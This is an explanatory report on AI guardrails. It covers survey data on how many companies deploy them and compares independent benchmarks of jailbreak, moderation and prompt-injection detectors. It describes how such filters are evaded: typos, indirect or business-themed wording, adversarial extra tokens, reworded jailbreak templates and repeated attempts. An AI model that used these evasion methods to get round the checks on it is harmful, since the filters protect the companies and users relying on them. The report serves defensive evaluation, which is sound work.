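The default protections for text models cover attacks by the user but not "document attacks", in which instructions are hidden in someone else's text, so a company that wants protection from malicious instructions in a web page has to add that shield. Microsoft trained and tested the four content filters specifically on eight languages, including English, German, Japanese and Chinese. The filters may work less well in other languages, and Microsoft advises customers to run their own tests.

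Amazon lets customers decide which applications use a guardrail. A company can create several guardrails in AWS, but an application has to refer to one when it calls the model. If the travel company's web team does this and its accounts team forgets, only the web chatbot is protected, even though both teams' tools use the same model from the same supplier. A count of companies that have an Amazon guardrail would still include the travel company, despite its unprotected accounts tool.

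### What surveys of companies have found

Default filters make surveys hard to interpret because respondents may not know their company has one. Survey reports also tend to combine four things that the table lists separately: using AI, having a guardrail, setting it to block, and applying it to every route by which text reaches a model.

| | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Using AI** | | |
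| Run generative AI in production | 70% | Check Point |
| **Owning a guardrail** | | |
| Use prompt filtering or other input or output controls | 34% | Darktrace |
| Have broadly deployed controls on model inputs and outputs | 17% | Check Point |
| **Blocking** | | |
| Can block malicious prompts in real time | 13% | Check Point |
| Can block unsafe outputs in real time | 5% | Check Point |
| **Covering every route** | | |
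| Have application security controls on their AI agents | 20% | Check Point |

The research firm Cybersecurity Insiders carried out the survey for Check Point. It questioned 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. The 34% comes from Darktrace's survey of more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Check Point and Darktrace presumably paid for the research, and because they sell security products, they gain if readers conclude that most businesses are poorly protected.

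One estimate of ownership is twice the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since random samples of this size would be off by only two or three percentage points, though neither sample is likely to be truly random. The difference in wording explains more. Darktrace let respondents tick every control they had, and any use of filtering counted. Check Point counted only broad deployment, and the other 83% include companies with pilots or partial deployments as well as companies with no plans.

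Both categories also cover more than guardrail classifiers. Check Point's examples include "tool-use authorization", which can be a simple rule about what an agent may do. But the 17% with broad controls is a share of all Check Point's respondents, and nearly a third of them don't run generative AI in production. If every company with broad controls does, the share among companies that run generative AI in production is about 24%.

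In Check Point's survey, 13% of respondents could block malicious prompts, 26% could only detect them and raise an alert, 49% could do neither, and 12% didn't know. An alert helps staff investigate, but only after the model has received the prompt.

Those percentages may understate guardrail use on companies' own chatbots. The question was about malicious prompts "sent to AI services", and some respondents probably thought of employees typing into ChatGPT. The 5% for outputs also seems low, given that Microsoft by default filters the answers of every standard Azure OpenAI text model. Some respondents may not have known about such filters or may not have trusted them enough to count them.

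Netskope's *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), another survey published by a security vendor, asked 1,253 security professionals how their companies mainly enforced AI policies. The most common answer was written rules that rely on employees' cooperation (31%), followed by real-time blocking at a network gateway (23%), scanning after the event (20%) and controls on employees' devices (15%). The remaining 11% had no AI security policies or didn't enforce them.

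The 23% does not measure the share of companies with a blocking guardrail. A gateway can block a whole website without reading any prompts, and 42% of Netskope's respondents said their controls could only allow or block an entire AI application. The question also asked for one main method, so a company with both a good guardrail and a strict rulebook could have chosen either.

Survey questions about "guardrails" are a poor measure of how many companies filter prompts or answers, because the word also covers other controls. For *The Governance Gap* (2026), the investment firm Georgian surveyed 252 technical decision makers at business software companies in March and April 2026. Only 6% had no guardrails, but the most common guardrail, at 75%, was a person who approves the AI's actions. The other options included isolated test environments, activity logs and lists of permitted actions. None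 of the options was specifically a filter on prompts or answers.

There is less evidence for earlier years. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found that nearly half of organisations were implementing generative AI but "only a fraction" had the guardrails or expertise to secure it, though Lakera had a commercial interest in that finding. Comparing years is risky even within one series. The share of Darktrace's respondents with a formal AI policy fell from 45% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Companies are unlikely to have dropped their policies on that scale, so the fall seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered or in what they considered formal.

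### Routes that bypass the guardrail

Even a guardrail that is set to block protects only the routes where it is installed. The travel company might have one on its website chatbot but none on the agent that reads suppliers' emails, the writing assistant that employees use in the browser, or the developer's script that calls the model directly. An attacker could use any of these unguarded routes instead of the chatbot.

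Check Point found that security controls were less common on AI applications that were less visible to the public. Of its respondents, 38% had application security controls on public AI websites, 32% on the connections between their software and AI services, 28% on the models' own access points and 20% on agents. Another 21% had no application security for AI. These figures include security controls of every kind, so guardrail classifiers are presumably less common.

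Agents are the least protected. Of the same respondents, 64% had agents in a pilot or in production, and fewer than a third of those had controls on them, even assuming that every company with such controls uses agents. Netskope's results are worse, with only 9% of its respondents able to reliably stop a risky action by an AI system before it happened. Another 24% could stop some such actions, 35% would find out from the logs, and 32% couldn't see what their agents did.

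In the Check Point survey, 42% of respondents said that staff bypassed AI security when it slowed them down, for example by pasting text into a personal account. A filter on the company's approved assistant doesn't check that text.

### Downloads and network traffic

Download counts for open models don't reliably measure adoption, because they don't show how much a model is used. The testing software from Waibl and colleagues downloads a guardrail model automatically the first time somebody runs it, so a researcher who tries a dozen guardrails in an afternoon can add a dozen downloads without deploying any of them. Download counts can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and use it to check millions of messages.

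Counts of network traffic are far larger but have even less to do with guardrails. Zscaler (2026), a security company that inspects its customers' internet traffic, recorded 989.3 billion AI transactions from about 9,000 organisations during 2025, 83% more than the year before. Articles that report a 91% increase use the figure from before Zscaler corrected its calculation in February 2026. The same press release also reports red-team results, which come from separate tests.

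The 989.3 billion transactions measure how much organisations use AI. ChatGPT accounted for 115 billion of them and the coding assistant Codeium for 42 billion. Zscaler's software may block a transaction because a company rule bars a particular website, even if nobody wrote a hostile prompt, so the share of traffic it blocks isn't a detection rate.

Zscaler also counted 410 million violations of data loss prevention rules connected with ChatGPT. These rules detect sensitive material leaving a company, such as Social Security numbers, source code and medical records. They overlap with the personal-data filters in many guardrail products, but a jailbreak that contains no company data would not violate the rules.

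## How do guardrails score on independent benchmarks?

Suppliers publish many of the test results for guardrails. Guardrails AI, for example, publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories. A few groups that don't sell guardrails have run their own comparisons. The most detailed, BELLS-O (Waibl et al., 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers on the same prompts and measured each one's detection rate, false positive rate, delay and cost.

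They compared specialised guardrails with general models used as judges, including frontier models (the most capable ones their developers offer) such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company can use the results to decide whether it needs a specialised product or could ask a general model if each text is harmful.

For content moderation, the best specialised products catch about as many harmful requests as the best general models and answer several times faster. General models are better at telling harmful jailbreaks from harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, but are slower, and the frontier models cost far more. Two specialised detectors do best on prompt injections.

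### Plain harmful requests

The moderation test has 1,400 prompts, of which 300 are harmless. The other 1,100 are harmful, with 100 in each of 11 categories that range from weapons of mass destruction to academic cheating. The researchers wrote 300 of the harmful prompts, took 420 from existing data sets and generated 380 with a language model. Two of them approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases.

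In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored well above the other systems, detecting about 97%. The researchers became suspicious because the generated prompts came from an uncensored Mistral model, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase them. The small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved, which suggests it had been responding to the other Mistral model's writing style.

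The table gives results for 12 of the 24 systems in this test.

| System | Kind | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Specialised | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
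| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Specialised | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Specialised | 52.9% | 1.7% | not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

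The gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b is small enough to be due to chance. Specialised products' scores range from 18% to 95%, so the choice of product matters much more than whether it is specialised or general-purpose.

Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and it ranked first partly because the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful. Its detection rate would have been 82.3% if they had counted "controversial" as harmless. The stricter setting would normally cause more false alarms, but this test contained no borderline prompts that could trigger them. A company whose customers ask awkward but legitimate questions should expect a worse trade-off between detection and false alarms.

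The general models all received the same one-line instruction, which suited some better than others. In separate trials on the same prompts, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or down to the minimum to save time and money, though more reasoning might have improved the verdicts.

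Azure scored low mainly because more than half of the test's categories fall outside the four harms that Microsoft's filters cover. It caught 93% of the sexual prompts and 90% of those on hate and on self-harm, but only 13% on privacy and 7% on hacking. Azure's figures come from a single run, while the other systems had five. OpenAI's free moderation service has a similar gap. It caught 38% of the prompts on manipulation, which includes scams and phishing, so its overall score of 74% is of little use to a travel company worried about fraud.

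The false positive rates in the table are imprecise because they are based on only 300 harmless prompts, so the difference between 0.0% and 0.3% is a single prompt. A system that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%. For a travel company with 99,900 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 1,300 false alarms a day.

Waibl and colleagues also tested the systems as output filters, using 1,300 pairs of requests and answers. Several systems that had done badly on requests alone improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 64.6% to 92.1%, and Llama Guard 4 from 70.4% to 82.3%. Instructions for hurting someone are presumably easier to classify than the question that prompted them. But these answers came from an uncensored model told to be as harmful as possible, and a commercial model tricked into answering might produce something less blatant.

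### Speed and cost

By median speed, the specialised systems were about five times faster than the general models on content moderation. Part of this gap comes from the test setup, because many specialised models ran on a chip the researchers rented, while requests to the general models travelled over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times faster.

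A customer waiting several seconds for a chatbot's reply may not notice whether a guardrail check takes 0.19 seconds (Qwen3Guard) or 1.04 seconds (GPT-5.2), but the delays add up for agents. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and the guardrail checks each call and its response, Qwen3Guard would add about 8 seconds and GPT-5.2 about 42.

Waibl and colleagues no longer claim that specialised systems are generally cheaper than frontier models. In an earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, covering 28 systems, they reported about 95% detection for the best specialised systems and 94% for frontier models, with false positives at or below 2%. They also reported that the specialised systems ran 5 to 10 times faster at about a tenth of the cost. In their current paper, they conclude that cost depends more on how a company runs the model than on which kind of model it is.

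Qwen3Guard, for example, cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when it checked one prompt at a time on an H100, a data-centre chip. That was twice the cost of using gpt-oss-120b through a hosted service. When the researchers gave Qwen3Guard 512 prompts at once on an older, cheaper chip, the cost fell to 0.4 cents per 1,000, far below that of any general model in the test.

The travel company couldn't get that price, because its 100,000 messages a day arrive at just over one a second on average, and collecting 512 of them would take more than seven minutes. Smaller batches would save less. Both of Qwen3Guard's prices also count only the time the chip spends working, but a company that reserves a chip pays for the idle hours too. At the paper's hourly rate, an H100 costs about $57 a day, while checking 100,000 prompts of the test's average length with GPT-5.2 would cost about $49.

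A large service that keeps its chips busy can run a specialised guardrail for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. A small company that reserves a chip may save nothing, but it can rent a specialised guardrail from a hosting service instead. Llama Guard 4 would cost about $5 a day that way, though it missed nearly a third of the harmful requests in this test. gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, would cost just over $6 a day and missed about 7%.

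### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The jailbreak test is much larger, with 19,049 prompts from four collections. The researchers created one collection by disguising 720 plain requests with 13 known techniques. Another came from a tool that combines several techniques in one prompt, and the other two are public collections. Some 1,945 of the prompts were harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak.

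| System | Kind | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless jailbreak-style requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 s |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 s |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 s |
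| PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Specialised | about 52% | about 31% | 0.03 s |

Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged four in five of the harmless requests, so it was mostly reacting to the way requests were disguised. The general models were much better at judging whether the underlying request was harmful.

How much false positives matter depends on a company's users. PIGuard's false positive rate was 0.3% on the ordinary harmless text in the injection tests, compared with 58.5% in the jailbreak test. A game studio whose players write elaborate role-play would probably see a rate closer to 58.5% and have a better reason than the travel company to pay for a general model. Some of the Prompt Guard alarms counted as false here are also correct by Meta's own definition of an attack.

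In the ICML abstract, frontier models cost 10 to 50 times as much as specialised detectors and took 5 to 10 times as long. In the current paper, their median delay is 37 times as long, and closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. GPT-5.2 cost $1.05 per 1,000 prompts, against 7 cents for PIGuard and about 1 cent for Protect AI's LLM Guard. But some general models are cheap. GPT-5 nano cost 6 cents per 1,000 prompts, slightly less than PIGuard, and caught about 89% of the jailbreaks, though it took 1.8 seconds per prompt.

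Newer models don't always catch more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 caught fewer than GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many as Sonnet 4.5, but both raised fewer false alarms than the models they replaced. Some models also failed to answer some prompts. The small gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on more than a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, and the researchers left those prompts out when they calculated its rates.

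When one method was used to obscure the text, 17 of the 19 systems tested caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts. The other two caught more, but they also flagged most of the harmless prompts obscured in the same way.

Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of prompt injections, slightly more than PIGuard, but it also flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. These figures are averages over two very different public collections. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 93.5% of the injections in one collection and 22.8% in the other, while GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and 36.5%. Prompt Guard 2's average of 58% is far from both of its results, and a buyer who saw only one of them would have misjudged the product.

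Each system's jailbreak and injection results come from a single run. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how a guardrail would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### The 2025 test and its critics

A year earlier, specialised products had looked much worse. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of them with six general models on BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O. The products were Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, Meta's Prompt Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo and WhyLabs' LangKit. The general models were asked only whether a prompt was harmful.

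BELLS used 990 plain prompts, which were harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 adversarial ones. Some adversarial prompts changed letters or symbols in a request, some wrapped it in a story, and others came from a model that kept refining its attempts.

The columns for plain and adversarial prompts appear to be swapped in the paper's main table. It shows LLM Guard catching 79.9% of plain harmful prompts and 0.2% of adversarial ones. But in the paper's breakdown of plain prompts by type of harm, LLM Guard scores 0% in nine of eleven categories and 3.3% in the other two. Lakera Guard's average across the same categories is 66.5%, the figure that the main table labels "adversarial". CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* also lists 79.9% as LLM Guard's adversarial rate. The table below therefore swaps the two columns back.

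| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Adversarial prompts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

Missing 95% or more of plain harmful requests does not make Prompt Guard or LLM Guard useless. Meta never built Prompt Guard to moderate content, and LLM Guard's results look like those of its injection detector alone. According to CeSIA, LLM Guard flagged about 80% of the harmless adversarial prompts, the same share as of the harmful ones. It was evidently detecting how the requests were disguised rather than what they were about, as an injection detector should.

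Mariaccia and colleagues designed BELLS on the assumption that detecting misuse is one general skill, not a set of separate tasks. This makes some sense for a buyer, since a company that installs only Prompt Guard has almost no protection against plain harmful requests. Prompt Guard's near-zero scores are a good reason not to rely on one product, but they are poor evidence that it performs badly at the task it was built for.

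The objection doesn't apply to all of the paper's results. Mariaccia and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 4, which Meta did build for moderation, on the plain prompts. It averaged about 63% across the eleven categories, below all six general models. The researchers ran NeMo, the best specialised product, with a general model, GPT-3.5, and an elaborate instruction.

For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues mostly tested each specialised product only on the job its developer intended, which removed the near-zero scores for injection detectors on plain requests. They also tested Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, which were not in the 2025 test. Llama Guard 4 was in both tests and did poorly in both. The better results for specialised moderators in 2026 therefore come at least partly from testing better moderators.

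BELLS also found that general-purpose models often answered requests that they had classed as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for up to 30% of such requests and Mistral Large for more than half. These models are old now, but the result suggests that asking a model to judge a request before it answers can add protection, even if the judge is the same model.

### GuardBench

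Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published GuardBench in 2024. It combines 40 data sets, five of them new, and covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

According to IBM Research, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places when GuardBench's public leaderboard opened, and the best four scored 85% or 86%. Models from NVIDIA and Meta took the other four places, with scores between 76% and 82%. IBM has an interest in this result, but Granite Guardian also led those companies' models on BELLS-O, where it caught 93.1% of plain harmful requests, against 87.6% for NVIDIA's moderation model and 70.4% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. IBM trained its models only on English data, so the GuardBench result is also some evidence that moderation skills carry over to other languages.

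GuardBench and BELLS tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether specialised guardrails work. For BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues deliberately chose five products that GuardBench had left out. GuardBench mostly covered moderation models and included only a limited set of jailbreaks.

Its results are now of limited use to a buyer because it predates the current guardrails and doesn't measure delay or cost. Most of its data sets were also public before the tests, so developers may have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% fall in performance on new prompts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, CeSIA kept the full BELLS data set private partly to stop developers from gaming the test. It has released the BELLS-O prompts to people who apply for access,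 which makes the results easier to check but may make future scores on the same prompts harder to trust.

### Wavestone's comparison of cloud guardrails

The consulting firm Wavestone tested products that the academic benchmarks mostly leave out. Its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* covers nine guardrails, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all run at their default settings. Two-thirds of the prompts were legitimate and one-third malicious, and some were deliberately ambiguous.

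All three cloud guardrails had F1 scores above 80%. Microsoft's never flagged a legitimate prompt, and Amazon's caught the most malicious ones. Guardrails AI and NeMo flagged every prompt. LLM Guard flagged none, and it also caught almost no plain harmful requests in BELLS.

NeMo flagged only about a fifth of the harmless prompts in BELLS, so it probably can distinguish a greeting from a threat. Developers are meant to configure its checks themselves, so a test of the default settings mostly measures those settings. The results are still useful because some customers will never change the defaults.

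The formula for F1, in which precision is the share of alarms that are right, helps in reading these scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

When a third of the prompts are malicious, a guardrail that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 33% and an F1 of 50%. An F1 of 50% in this test can therefore mean the guardrail does nothing useful.

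The score also depends heavily on what share of prompts are malicious. A guardrail that catches 90% of malicious prompts and flags 5% of legitimate ones would have an F1 of 90% on Wavestone's mix, but about 3% on the travel company's traffic, which contains far fewer malicious prompts.

Other summary scores can mislead too. Wang and colleagues averaged five measures, including delay and memory use, and Meta's Prompt Guard came first although it missed many attacks. CeSIA's live leaderboard for BELLS-O gives detection, false positives, delay and cost equal weight by default, but users can change the weights, which makes sense for a company that mainly fears one disastrous answer.

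Wavestone then tested the three cloud guardrails with Promptfoo, a tool that automatically generates many jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each guardrail blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. Raising the sensitivity of Amazon's and Google's guardrails made them block more attacks but also more legitimate prompts, and some attacks still got through at the highest setting. Microsoft's guardrail stopped the most serious attacks but did worse overall than the other two did at their lowest settings.

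These are the best results for cloud products in any of the independent tests, and they are hard to reconcile with the 52.9% for Microsoft's filter in BELLS-O. The prompts were different, and BELLS-O used only the part of Microsoft's service that detects harmful content. Wavestone also used the guardrails to check the inputs and outputs of Google's Gemma 2 model, and it doesn't explain whether it counted the model's own refusals as blocks. If it did, the scores partly reflect Gemma's refusals.

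### Detection by at least one filter

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks against whole systems, with filters on both the input and the output. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter. Most earlier studies that reported high success rates had attacked models without filters, so Xin and colleagues conclude that this work may have overestimated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice. They also found that the filters could strike a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

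Nearly every technique is detected by at least one filter, but different techniques may require different filters. A buyer usually has only one or two, which may miss techniques that other filters detect.

Suppose there are ten filters, each of which detects 30% of techniques, and their successes are unrelated. The share of techniques that at least one of them detects is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

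Together, the ten filters detect nearly every technique, but any one of them alone would miss 70%.

The jailbreak results from Waibl and colleagues show a similar gap in real products. They divided the prompts in their own collection into nine groups by technique. In each group, at least one of the five specialised detectors caught more than 79% of the prompts. But the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught more than half in only two groups, and PIGuard in four. Lakera Guard caught more than half in eight, but it also flagged 54% of the harmless prompts in the collection.

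A company could try to get the combined protection by installing every filter and blocking whatever any of them flags, but the false alarms would add up too. If ten filters each wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 18%. The company would also pay for ten checks on every message.

Xin and colleagues make a good argument against judging a chatbot that has a filter by how easily people can jailbreak the model without one. But a buyer still needs results for the specific filter and threshold it plans to use.

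### The tests compared

| Test | Who ran it | What they tested | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O, moderation of requests | Waibl and colleagues | 24 specialised and general systems | 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless | Best specialised system caught 94.9%, best general model 93.5% |
| BELLS-O, jailbreaks | Waibl and colleagues | 5 specialised detectors, 14 general models | 19,049, including 1,945 harmless | GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts; Lakera Guard 95.3% and 81.9% |
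| BELLS-O, injections | Waibl and colleagues | The same 19 systems | 2,228, including 1,766 harmless | PIGuard caught 92.1%, best general model 69.2% |
| BELLS | Mariaccia and colleagues | 5 specialised products and 6 general models; Llama Guard 4 on plain prompts only | 990 plain, over 5,000 adversarial | GPT-4 caught 87% of both kinds; LLM Guard caught 0.2% of plain harmful prompts and 79.9% of adversarial ones |
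| GuardBench | European Commission's Joint Research Centre; results as told by IBM Research | Guardrail models, mostly for moderation | 40 data sets in five languages | Granite Guardian led with 86%; NVIDIA's and Meta's best models scored 76% to 82% |
| Cloud and open-source comparison | Wavestone | 9 guardrails at default settings | One-third malicious, two-thirds legitimate; automated attacks on the 3 cloud products | Cloud products scored above 80% on F1 and blocked 95% to 97% of automated attacks |
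| Jailbreaks against filtered systems | Xin and colleagues | Input and output filters around a model | A range of jailbreak techniques | At least one filter detected nearly every technique |

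## Why can benchmark scores overstate robustness?

A guardrail that catches 95% of the attacks in a benchmark may stop far fewer than 95% of attackers. BELLS-O and most of the other tests compared so far used a fixed test set, meaning the testers didn't change the prompts in response to the guardrail. The detection rate is an average over those prompts.

A benchmark score is an average over many texts, but an attacker only has to find one text that would achieve their goal and that scores below the guardrail's threshold for flagging. A guardrail could flag 99.9% of all the texts that would achieve that goal if they reached the model and still miss thousands.

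The average may also be too high because test prompts often resemble the prompts the developer trained the guardrail on. Even an accurate average covers only single attempts, while a real attacker can retry and learn from each answer.

### Test prompts that resemble the training data

Developers and testers use many of the same public prompt collections. If a test prompt or a close variant was in the training data, a guardrail classifier may flag it because the wording is familiar but miss the same request in new words.

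*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a November 2025 paper by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, compares how guardrails perform on public and new prompts. Young ran ten downloadable guardrail models, from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a respectable setting, such as corporate work or academic research.

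All nine models with separate figures had lower accuracy (the share of prompts labelled correctly) on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B, which came first in BELLS-O's moderation test, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Accuracy fell partly because the mix of prompts changed. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that rarely flags anything labels nearly all harmless prompts correctly, so its accuracy drops on a set with few of them even if it catches the same share of attacks. The last two columns below estimate the detection rate alone, using Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts. The estimates are ranges because each model could have labelled anywhere from 0 to 10 of the harmless new prompts correctly.

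| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
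| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three models that did best on public prompts did much worse on new ones, and Qwen3Guard caught only about a third as many of the new attacks as of the public ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy also halved, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Familiar wording is only one possible explanation for the top-ranked models' losses. The new prompts were also harder, because Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Across all ten models, 87% of the business-themed attacks got through. Young acknowledges that the results can't separate the effect of memorised training data from that of a change in difficulty or style. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

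*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 13 guardrail models and two set-ups of a general model from Mistral on 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones, altering the wording in several ways without changing their meaning. Both researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which also published GuardBench.

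Llama Guard 3 8B was by far the most downloaded of these models. It missed 1% of the unsafe requests in their original form and 32% when the researchers rewrote them in indirect language. One typo in each key word made it miss between 6% and 13%, depending on the kind of typo. When the researchers used an automated search against each model to choose a single extra token to add, Llama Guard missed 54%, and all 15 models missed an average of 44.5%.

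IBM's four Granite Guardian models seemed far more robust, missing at most 4% of harmful requests with any one kind of typo. But they also flagged between 7% and 62% of safe requests with typos, compared with 1% to 3% of the same requests spelt correctly. They were evidently treating odd spelling as a sign of harm, and a test without misspelt safe requests would have counted this as robustness.

In the same study, Bassani and Sanchez tested for training overlap by rewording a well-known jailbreak template while keeping its logic. All four Granite models caught at least 98% of the unsafe requests placed in the original template. With the reworded template, they missed between 29% and 98% when the attacker could pick the best of five versions for each request. Because the requests and the template's logic stayed the same, this is better evidence than Young's that the models had learned particular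 wording. However, the test used 100 English requests and models that are now old, and the main model may still refuse a request that passes the guardrail.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that classifiers learn the style of their training examples more than the exact attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public data sets. In the usual test, on unseen prompts from the same sources as the training data, the AUC was 0.996. In a stricter test, Fomin left each data set out of the training in turn and tested on it, and the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the chance of a random harmless prompt outscoring a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

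Six of the data sets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could get most answers right by recognising where a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor. The classifiers in the study read a model's internal activity, which most guardrail products don't do, but the problem with the test design applies to any classifier.

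Liu (2026) tested 15 released prompt injection detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. One test used BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The others used text from the simulated tools of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table shows the share of injections five of the detectors caught when the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate in each test. The last column shows how often they flagged harmless AgentDojo text at their default threshold.

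| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and close to the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of those inputs contained the attack strings used in Liu's BIPIA test, so the test was fair by the usual standard, but the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables.

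PIGuard was no better at catching attacks from its training data when they appeared in a new context. The training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts carrying those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the texts carrying the other nine. The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on text that looks like the output of an agent's tools, came first on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the parts of the detector's training data that contain agent-style injections.

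For a buyer, the false positive results are the most useful part of the paper. Detectors that flagged a lot of harmless text on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, but a high detection rate on one was a poor predictor of the rate on the other. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have interrupted about 60% of AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack.

### Attackers who can retry

Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is one minus the probability that they all fail:

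$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A guardrailed system that stops 95% of attack attempts may score well on a benchmark, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

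The table also shows that a guardrail has to cut an attacker's chance of success per attempt to about 0.1% to keep the overall chance across 50 attempts to 5%.

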